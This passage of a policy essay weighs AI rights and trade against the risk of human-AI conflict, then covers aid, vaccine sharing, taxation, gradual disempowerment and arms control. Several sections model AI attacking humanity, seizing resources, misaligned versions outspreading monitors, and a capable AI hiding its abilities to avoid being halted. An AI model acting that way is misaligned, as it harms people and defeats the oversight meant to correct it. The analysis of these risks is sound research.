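Trade avoids this difficulty because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because after a breach there might be no court left, but a court could enforce a sale. In Salib and Goldstein's model, enough trade changes the payoffs. Each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

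| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | Over 5,000 each |

Contract rights would be useless to an AI that could not keep what it earned, so it would also need property rights. It would need tort rights, which let a victim claim compensation for harm, because otherwise people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted their terms. The law already gives all three kinds of rights to corporations, which people generally don't think have feelings.

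Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a stag hunt, so peace still depends on trust. Under their payoffs, if lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it is at least 50% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 5,100, each needs to be about 91% sure. A law recognising AI rights might provide some of this trust by showing that people intended to cooperate.

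Patience matters more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They give later gains full weight, and say that discounting them would generally just mean more exchanges before trade became the better choice. But if each side valued each round 1% less than the one before, endless exchanges worth 3 each would total only 300. Trade would have to bring each side more than 50 a round to be worth more than 5,000. The argument therefore depends on gains from trade that are large compared with the prize for winning a war, as well as a long future to collect them in.

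It also needs people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AI became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would still do better to pay an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, which people need to stay alive, it might do better to take the energy and let them starve.

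Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself, and that trade could make a moderately powerful AI rich enough to become that powerful. They would therefore combine an AI's rights with duties, such as disclosing how it uses computing power, and would not let it copy or improve itself freely.

### What if AI stops needing people?

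Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that trade will not protect people once AI is far more capable than they are. The first of the argument's four premises defines a relationship as mutualistic only if both sides do better than they would without each other. For people, this means doing better than they did before AI. A peaceful bargain could therefore be better for people than a fight and still fail this test.

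The second premise is that people will be better off than before AI only if they have enough leverage over it or it cares enough about them. Mohseni derives this from a model in which people and an AI divide a stock of resources. If an AI that cares nothing for people could produce 70% as much without their help, it would give up at most 30% of the resources to keep that help. People would need 20% to live as well as before if AI had made resources five times as productive in human hands, so both sides could gain from a deal. But if the AI could produce 90% as much alone, it would offer at most 10%, and people would end up worse off. Even when a deal could benefit both sides, an AI that bargains hard may give people only what it must to keep them working.

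People might also have leverage if they could harm the AI's interests when bargaining failed. Salib and Goldstein, for example, suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In Mohseni's model, such a threat can make up for some loss of the AI's dependence on people, but only while the damage is large compared with what the AI can produce.

The third premise is that people lose both kinds of leverage as AI becomes more capable. Robots might eventually run the whole supply chain for computing, and any damage people could do might become trivial to a very productive AI. Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it from the model. Comparative advantage shows only that people would add something to the AI's output, which is not enough to answer the premise. To stay as well off as before, people would have to add more than the share of resources they need.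 They would also have to avoid undercutting one another, since an AI that could buy the same help from anyone would pay very little for it.

This premise is the easiest to doubt, because new kinds of human work might keep appearing. Mohseni accepts that, if so, AI might keep depending on people. But the premise seems plausible for an AI that could do everything people do and build its own machines, and Salib and Goldstein's proposal has no remedy for that case.

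If people do lose their leverage, only the AI's alignment can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni finds that this alignment would have to be almost perfect if the AI kept seeking more resources as its abilities grew. An AI with limited wants would need much less alignment. An AI that could get what it wanted without competing for land, energy or materials might leave people alone.

The fourth premise is that alignment will last only while someone reliably penalises misaligned systems. It depends on the assumption that AI versions that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned versions leave people 20% of the resources and misaligned versions leave them nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and confiscate 30% of their resources, the average penalty is 15%, less than the 20% that aligned versions give up, so the misaligned versions spread. Confiscating 50%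 of their resources would raise the average penalty to 25% and stop them. Developers can also penalise a bad model by retiring it, and customers by abandoning it, so the premise is less bleak while people still choose which systems to run.

Mohseni's conclusion only partly conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Salib and Goldstein mainly want to prevent a catastrophic war, so a peaceful bargain would be a success by their standard even if it left people somewhat poorer than before AI. Mohseni agrees that leverage can give people time, and recommends using it to secure commitments and better alignment. Contract rights might help during that time, but they are a poor substitute for alignment afterwards.

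### Could people and AI systems agree on peace?

Even when peace would benefit both sides, they might fail to agree on terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies political scientists' explanations of war to this problem. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any division that gives both more than 40% is better than war. But if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%. Together they expect 112% of the resources, so no division can satisfy both.

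Disagreements of this kind seem likely because people and AI systems have never fought a war, and scores on AI tests are weak evidence of who would win one. Goldstein recommends better tests, but these may not be enough. In Mohseni's model, a capable AI that expects people to halt it has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is well aligned.

Rapid progress in AI would also make promises hard to believe, as happens between rival states when their relative power is changing. Some terms of an agreement would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would become weaker, and one that won the right to improve itself would become stronger, so even a compromise could make the next negotiation harder.

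If a war between humans and AI systems did start, the two sides might struggle to limit it. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to lose. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might stand in human cities. Goldstein's suggestions include limiting the growth of AI capabilities, giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, and letting them take part in democratic politics. Territory and votes might make peace more attractive to AI systems but would also give them more power, which Goldstein expects to be one cause of war.

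### Rights that an AI might be owed

None of these arguments depends on whether an AI can suffer. A separate reason to give an AI rights is that it may have welfare, meaning its life can go well or badly for it. If it does, its treatment is a question of inclusion.

Nobody knows how to settle whether an AI has welfare. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or only goals that can be frustrated. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness. Some try to explain it by flows of information, which a computer might reproduce, and others by the physics of living brains.

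Because of this uncertainty, Salib and Goldstein advise even people who care mainly about AI welfare to argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety. That argument doesn't depend on generosity, and the rights it supports would let an AI pursue whatever is good for it. This is sensible advice for systems strong enough to bargain. But a weak system that could suffer would threaten nobody, so human safety would provide little reason to protect it, much as with a farmed hen. The same argument might also support extensive rights for a powerful system that felt nothing.

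The two kinds of reason can also conflict over a single system. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems rights to privacy and reproduction for the sake of human safety, but they accept that the systems' welfare might be a reason to grant those rights. They also think people could cancel AI rights after a disaster with fewer moral qualms than they could cancel human rights. That would be much harder to defend if the systems could suffer, especially if most of them had done nothing wrong.

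Lawmakers have so far shown little interest in either kind of right, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Some developers have been more cautious. In 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. The company gave up very little by doing this, so it is weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for an AI they believed could suffer.

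Such a belief would also be hard to establish. Campaigners against the slave trade could point to the testimony of people such as Olaudah Equiano, who described his enslavement in a 1789 book. An AI system's statements about its feelings are much weaker evidence, because developers train it on human writing and can also train it to say that it has feelings or that it doesn't.

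## What does the record on sharing wealth show, and would AI make sharing easier?

Sharing is easier to measure than inclusion because governments publish what they spend. Their accounts show that people in rich countries share a great deal with one another and very little with anyone else.

The economic historian Peter Lindert traced the growth of sharing within countries in *Growing Public* (2004). In 1880, no government he studied spent much more than 1% of national income on poor relief, pensions, health and housing. Rich countries now spend about 21% on average, and France spends about 30%. Some of this spending is closer to saving than to giving, since most workers who pay for other people's pensions will later draw their own. But taxes and benefits make incomes considerably more equal in nearly every rich country.

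### Aid

Rich countries gave 0.26% of their national income in aid in 2025, according to the OECD (2026). Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the UN's 0.7% target, set in 1970. Rich countries spend roughly eighty times as much on welfare at home as on aid.

The 2025 figure followed the largest annual fall in aid on record, 23.1% after inflation. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9% in 2026, which would leave aid for health 29% to 46% lower than in 2024. Aid for malaria control could fall by almost 60%. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 if donors kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025, so the cuts are not a result of donors becoming poorer.

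Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American cuts, if they lasted, would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The uncertainty range is about 8 million to 20 million deaths. The final number could be lower if other donors or the affected governments replace some of the lost programmes, which they may do. Saving a fraction of 1% of national income would not justify even the 8 million deaths at the bottom of the range.

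### Vaccines

COVID-19 tested whether countries would share vaccines that they all urgently wanted. In 2020, governments and health organisations set up COVAX to buy vaccines in bulk and distribute them to every participating country. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

Rich countries joined COVAX and also placed their own orders. According to So and Woo in the *BMJ*, high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved 51% of the doses on order by mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine. COVAX had raised too little money to compete for the earliest supplies. It also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and the Indian government held back exports when infections surged in the spring of 2021.

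COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, when fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose. When it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its deadline, it had delivered nearly two billion, just short of its target. Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that vaccinating 40% of every country's population by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization (WHO) had urged, would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths.

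COVAX still did better than earlier efforts. Its first doses reached Ghana less than three months after Britain began vaccinating, while some older vaccines took more than a decade to reach poor countries. Governments evidently will share a scarce product, but only after supplying their own voters. A similar delay with AI could do more lasting damage if the countries that had it first used the time to build a lead that others could never close.

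Governments negotiated a Pandemic Agreement to share better in the next pandemic. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reported in May 2025 that they approved it in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of it free. But governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and the agreement cannot take effect without it.

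Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would in return share the products they developed from them. Negotiators missed a deadline in May 2026, when WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. They now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

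Countries disagree mainly about whether to bind manufacturers by contract. Nearly all the developing countries' regional groups wanted manufacturers to sign standard contracts, while the European Union opposed this as too "transactional" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). African governments would go further and let countries or regions keep control of pathogen data until a company had signed a contract to share the benefits. Indonesia's delegate said in November that no country wants its response to a pandemic to depend on charity (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

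After COVAX, their insistence is easy to understand. A company has good reason to promise vaccines while it needs the pathogen, but less reason to deliver them once rich governments are bidding for them. Developing countries therefore want to settle the terms while they have something to withhold. They may not have even that advantage if companies can get the genetic sequence elsewhere. Most countries have still less to withhold from AI developers, who already have plenty of data and customers. A few control minerals or data centre sites, but they could usually expect to be paid themselves rather than to secure a share for everyone.

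### A minimum tax with an exception

Governments have made more progress on taxing multinational companies. In 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed that large companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference. Suppose a German company reports €100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%. Germany can collect the missing €10 million, and if it does not, other countries where the company operates can. The low-tax country no longer attracts business by forgoing the €10 million, so it might as well collect the money itself.

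A country that stays outside the tax agreement loses revenue to those that take part, so the agreement can enforce itself. This incentive is the reverse of the one in Barrett's pollution example, where countries gained by staying outside.

It did not work against the United States. Congress never adopted the rules, and in 2025 it considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied them to American companies. Congress dropped the idea after the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt those companies. *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package for global minimum tax agreed* (Göbel and Behrens, January 2026) reported that all 147 countries and territories in the wider negotiations had accepted a package containing the exemption. The official reason is that American law already taxes these profits adequately (Mayer Brown, *OECD Pillar Two side by side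 system and new safe harbors*, 2026). Alvarez & Marsal (2026) noted that no other country had qualified for the same treatment.

Foreign governments can still top up the tax on profits that American companies report within their borders (EY, 2026), but they can no longer tax profits that those companies report in a third country with low taxes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so the exemption covers the companies most likely to make enormous profits from AI. The agreement is still an achievement, because it led small tax havens to change their laws. But it binds weak countries much more firmly than it binds the United States, which matters most for sharing the gains from AI.

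### Do voters object to sharing?

Voters may be more generous than this history suggests. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) analysed surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries and found strong support for global taxes that would help poor countries. It also studied 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain in more depth. Its main proposal was a global carbon price that would fund a basic income of about $30 a month for everyone in the world. Even when told what this would cost a typical person in their own country, about three-quarters of the Europeans and 54% of the Americans supported it.

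Survey respondents may claim support they don't feel, so Fabre and colleagues tested for insincerity. They asked some respondents only how many policies on a list they supported, which let people reject the global plan without revealing it, and support did not fall. Majorities were also willing to sign a petition that the researchers promised to send to the head of government. When respondents chose between imaginary political platforms, they were more likely to prefer one that included the carbon plan or a global tax on millionaires. These results fit the finding that people often underestimate how many others would pay to limit global warming.

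Fabre and colleagues conclude that public opinion does not keep global redistribution out of politics. The actual reasons are less certain. A voter may sincerely support the idea and still choose a party for its policies on prices or crime. The people who would gain most are foreigners without a vote, and those who would pay most can afford lobbyists. A global tax also needs many governments to act together, so no politician can promise to deliver one.

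Voters also know little about what their governments already give. In a 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up 26% of the federal budget. The true figure was about 1%, which politicians who wanted to cut aid had no reason to repeat. The share of respondents who said the country spent too much on aid fell from 58% to 34% after they learned the true figure.

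### Would abundance make sharing easy?

Optimists hope that AI will make giving cost so little that people's reluctance to give hardly matters. Bostrom and colleagues rely on this idea when they propose that a state made rich by AI should give away a tiny part of its income.

Ending extreme poverty would take a small share of world output, and AI could make that share smaller. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, which is the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. If they fall short of that line by an average of $1 a day, making up the difference would cost about $290 billion a year, or 0.24% of the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. If AI multiplied output by ten and the gap stayed the same, the cost would be 0.024% of output.

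Actual costs could be lower, because a dollar buys more in poor countries, or higher, because no government knows exactly who is poor and by how much. Allowing for both, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) estimated in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* that cash transfers could nearly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of world output.

These figures also weaken the case for optimism, because rich countries could pay that much now. If they had met the 0.7% target in 2025, they would have given about $295 billion more, enough to close the gap in the example. Extreme poverty therefore persists for reasons other than scarcity. Donors gave about 0.5% of their income in the early 1960s and give about half that share today, even though their people now earn more than three times as much.

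An optimist can answer that aid could grow without donors becoming more generous. If their incomes rose tenfold and they still gave 0.26% of income, aid would reach $1.7 trillion a year. Even if they then cut that share by five-sixths, they would still give $290 billion a year.

But the money would have to reach the poorest people, and donors often have other priorities. In 2025, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in aid, including money from EU institutions. That was more than the OECD's donor countries gave directly to all the least developed countries combined. Europeans had good reasons to help Ukraine, but they had more to do with Europe's own security than with extreme poverty.

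Most people who have escaped extreme poverty did so without much aid. About 2.3 billion people lived on less than $3 a day in 1990, and the number fell mainly because people in China, India and elsewhere found more productive work. AI could end extreme poverty without any generosity if it likewise makes poor people's work more valuable, but if it replaces their work, they will depend on generosity far more than they do now.

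### Did people get a share because others needed them?

Pessimists doubt that generosity created the welfare state. They think rulers and owners shared wealth because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave poorer men the vote largely to prevent revolution, and that redistribution followed. Scheve and Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. People argued that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should at least pay more tax. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 15% in 1916 to 77% in 1918.

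The difference between domestic welfare and foreign aid fits this account. Rich governments give very little to poor people abroad, from whom they need very little. Advanced AI could put many of these governments' own citizens in a similar position, since a government with automated factories and weapons might not need their work, taxes or military service.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can receive substantial support without being useful to anyone in power. Few of them work and almost none fight in wars, yet pensions are the largest part of social spending in most rich countries. Pensioners keep their share because they vote in large numbers, and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old themselves. But today's pensioners live among millions of people who are still useful and who want the system to survive until they retire.

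Oil states show what may happen when a government doesn't depend on its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, warns that governments living on revenue from AI could lose their reason to look after citizens. It says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both use oil money to give their citizens public services and government jobs, but those citizens cannot vote their rulers out, and the foreigners who do much of the work get far less. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it saves the revenue in a fund for present and future citizens. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments come to depend on AI. People who already have firm control over their government may keep a share of a windfall, but that control would be hard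 to gain afterwards.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this worry into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They first observe that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being needed. A government that ruins its workers loses their taxes, and a dictator who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.

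AI could weaken both kinds of influence without anyone intending it. A company that kept people in jobs AI could do better and more cheaply would lose customers to competitors that used AI, and ministries and armies would face similar pressure to replace people. As wages shrank, businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Governments would get more of their revenue from AI and less from workers, and automated police would not refuse orders. AI systems would also produce more of what people read and watch, so ideas could spread even if they were bad for the people who held them.

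Kulveit and colleagues add that each of these changes would make the others harder to resist. Companies that had grown rich through automation could lobby for weaker rules, and people who admired AI might come to see human control as inefficient. People normally use the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state, but all three could be drifting in the same direction. Even if no AI system rebelled, the result could be a catastrophe in which people had no meaningful say over the future and perhaps could not even get what they need to live.

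Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages would not leave humanity poor, because people would own the machines and receive the income they produced. The owners' AI systems could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. Davidson also doubts that the few people running the leading governments and companies would let themselves lose control. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and their small number would make it possible to agree on how to stop it. He thinks the more likely danger, unless AI systems are misaligned, is that a small group of people would end up with nearly all the power.

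That objection offers little reassurance about whether wealth would be shared. Most people own little besides a home and perhaps a pension, and hundreds of millions own almost nothing. If a few thousand shareholders owned the productive economy, it would be a disaster for everyone else's prospects, even if humanity as a whole kept control.

Ownership may also be less secure than Davidson assumes, because it depends on a state to enforce it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Human shareholders could similarly keep legal title to AI companies while losing real influence over what the companies did. Davidson could fairly reply that Parliament took power from English kings, partly by civil war, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

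Davidson also argues that people could deal with these problems as they appeared, with better information and help from AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related objection that gradual scenarios show societies sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, although people threatened by new technology usually organise against it. Their reactions could slow, reverse or redirect the process, and might begin before the technology arrived.

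Both points make an unnoticed slide less likely. But the resistance Jedlička describes would have to come early, because people might lose their means of resisting as the problem grew. A strike works when an employer needs the strikers, and by the time most workers were sure that AI threatened their position, employers might need little of their labor.

People who lost their jobs would still have their votes, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a legal form in which AI agents could hold assets. It accepts that the agents would accumulate resources, but argues that voters could regulate them and redistribute some of the gains to displaced workers. The example of pensioners suggests that this could work in an established democracy. Redistribution through voting offers less to the majority of the world's people, who live under autocracies, and nothing to people outside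 the countries where the AI companies pay taxes.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

In 2017, AI researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, adopted a list of principles, one of which said that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. In *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018), the psychologist Joshua Greene explains this principle as a message to whoever first gets advanced AI: "It's not yours." Thousands of people have endorsed the list, but it does not require anyone to pay anything.

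In 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In one version, the company would pay nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that made $2.4 trillion in profit would owe about $250 billion, or about a tenth of its profits. That would pay most of the cost of closing the extreme poverty gap.

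Only the company would have to agree, and signing would cost it little while such profits seemed unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that goodwill from the public and employees would persuade companies to sign, and they wanted a contract that a court could enforce. But a company might avoid paying by moving its profits to a related business, and investors might prefer a rival that had not signed. No leading developer has adopted the clause.

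OpenAI once had something like it. From 2019, it capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025, it removed the caps and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake is very valuable, and may do more good than a share of profits that might never have come. But the company changed its promise just as huge profits were becoming easier to imagine.

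*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers what could be shared besides profits. Companies and governments could provide the means of building AI, such as chips, data and trained staff, or give people access to finished systems. They could also transfer money, for instance through a global development fund or by giving away shares in AI companies.

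Each option has a different weakness. Giving poorer countries chips and expertise would make them more independent, but would also allow more people to build dangerous systems. Giving them access to a finished system is safer, but the provider could withdraw it, or threaten to, to win concessions on other issues. Giving money avoids both problems, but depends on donors who have just made the largest aid cuts on record. Markets might spread the benefits anyway, since people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. But people need electricity and an internet connection to use them, which is why Dennis and colleagues recommend paying for basic digital infrastructure first.

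The most promising idea in their report is that a government with advanced AI could offer access to countries that agreed to follow safety rules, so it would get something in return for sharing. That would be more like trade than aid, and trade has a better record. The American or Chinese government would have to agree, as would the companies, and neither government has offered such a deal to the world. The United States has started a programme to promote exports of American AI, but these are mostly sales to win customers and allies. The United Nations set up a forum on AI governance in 2025, where governments can discuss sharing but nobody has to pay for it.

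The economist Kaushik Basu worries more about concentrated power than about poverty. In a 2026 essay in The Manila Times, he argues that a basic income would not be enough if a tiny elite controlled advanced AI, because that elite could still dominate everyone else. He proposes a "universal basic share", which would limit how much of the world's wealth any person or small group could hold. He adds that even today's millionaires might want such a limit, since they too could end up powerless.

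Basu gives no figure for the limit and doesn't explain who would enforce it. Nearly every country that could shelter a large fortune would have to agree, including the United States, which walked out of UN negotiations on tax cooperation in February 2025. No country has adopted anything like Basu's limit, and governments have rejected much milder proposals. In June 2025, the French Senate voted down a minimum tax of 2% a year on fortunes above €100 million.

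Public ownership would require fewer parties to agree, because a single legislature could buy or take shares in its country's AI companies and pay the dividends to the public. Supporters argue that everyone should own part of these companies' AI systems because they are trained on what all of humanity has written. Alaska has paid each resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. The payments are so popular that politicians find them hard to cut, which makes them somewhat more secure than aid. No country has yet set up a comparable dividend from frontier AI companies.

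If people should own a share of AI because it was built from humanity's writings, then foreigners should be owners too, but a legislature answers only to its own voters. Alaska's dividend goes to Alaskans, and an American AI fund on the same model would pay Americans. The girl in the Azerbaijani village, who shared the risk, would still have to depend on gifts.

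## Have states managed to restrain dangerous technologies, and are they restraining AI?

States have often found restraint easier than sharing, because a state that holds back can ask its rivals to do the same. They have agreed to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and greenhouse gases. Some of these limits worked far better than others, and the reasons suggest what an agreement on AI would need.

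### Four attempts at restraint

| | Parties | Cost of restraint | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Every country | Low, once substitutes existed | Countries report their own figures, and scientists measure the air | Use of the banned chemicals has fallen by about 99% |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 countries | High for states that wanted nuclear weapons, low for the five allowed to keep them | International inspectors | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than people feared |
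| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 countries | Low for states that saw little use for the weapons | None | No state admits to having the weapons, but the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) and Paris Agreement (2015) | Nearly every country in the Paris Agreement | High | Countries report their own emissions | Emissions are still rising, but more slowly |

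The Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the 1980s, the American government estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country joined in. The United States therefore never faced a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so they gained little by staying out. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay to switch to substitutes.

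Cheating on the protocol is hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal factories.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now: the original five, three countries that never joined the treaty (India, Israel and Pakistan), and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason,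 since American protection also persuaded countries such as Japan and West Germany that they did not need the bomb. Inspections also failed at times, missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

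The United States, by contrast, had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for others. In 2001, it rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, arguing that inspectors would still miss cheats and might expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ warfare.

Climate agreements have involved the most expensive restraint, because nearly every economy runs on fossil fuels. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty when it was about to miss its target. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because it let each choose its own target and set no penalty for missing it. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached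 another record in 2025. Even so, the UN Environment Programme now projects 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from the 3–3.5°C it projected in 2015, partly because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper.

AI has some of the worst features of these cases. Restraint would be expensive, as it is with fossil fuels, because a company that slows down gives up revenue as well as its lead. No known substitute for more capable AI would bring the same profits without the danger. A secret AI project might be almost as hard to recognise as a secret germ laboratory. AI is easier to restrain in one respect, since only a few companies and two governments are at the frontier for now.

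### Failures that left no treaty

A list of treaties makes restraint look easier than it is, because it leaves out negotiations that produced nothing. The most important failed negotiations concerned the atomic bomb. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect every country and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

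The Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb, wanted the United States to disarm first. It also objected to the inspections and to losing its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Lists of treaties also leave out cases where people showed restraint without a treaty. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some kinds of genetic engineering, and laboratories waited until a conference the next year had agreed on safety rules. But these scientists stood to lose only a little time by waiting and had no billion-dollar products to protect, so their restraint is a poor guide to how AI companies will behave.

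### Why states refuse inspections

Two rivals that would be just as secure with half as many weapons each could save money by agreeing to cut, but states seldom make such agreements. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the real question is why states refuse to let their rivals inspect them closely enough to remove that fear.

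Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can find forbidden weapons will also learn other things, such as where the permitted weapons are and how to destroy them. In their model, inspections must be thorough enough that a cheat would expect to get caught, which they call the transparency requirement. Inspections must also meet a security requirement, which is that they reveal too little for the other side to gain by using what it learned to attack or to build up its own forces.

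Suppose inspectors would have to visit at least 60 of a country's 100 military sites to deter cheating, but a rival that had seen more than 40 could destroy the country's forces in a surprise attack. Then no number of visits would both deter cheating and protect the country from such an attack. If the rival would have to see more than 80 sites to carry out the attack, any number of visits from 60 to 80 would work.

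In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing useful for an attack, however tempting it is to cheat. Even a rival that would respond slowly to cheating loses nothing by signing, because it would respond just as slowly without a deal.

Some limits need much less intrusive inspections than others. Inspectors would check a ban on making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium by visiting a few large plants. They might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, because the work is done on a small scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. The same inspection is also more dangerous to a closed country whose army runs the sites than to an open country where civilian firms run them.

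Coe and Vaynman test this theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had stopped its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world was never reassured, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections of all kinds of armaments, but Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

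These cases show that governments worried about exposure, but a government that doesn't want a deal can also use security as an excuse. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be open to a deal before it matters whether anyone could enforce it. Hostility doesn't always prevent a deal, since states have managed to control arms in tense times as well as calm ones, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

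### Could anyone check a limit on AI?

The largest data centres are hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and infrared cameras can detect their heat from a distance. But outsiders cannot see what the chips are doing, and the same chips can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. This makes AI an extreme case of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

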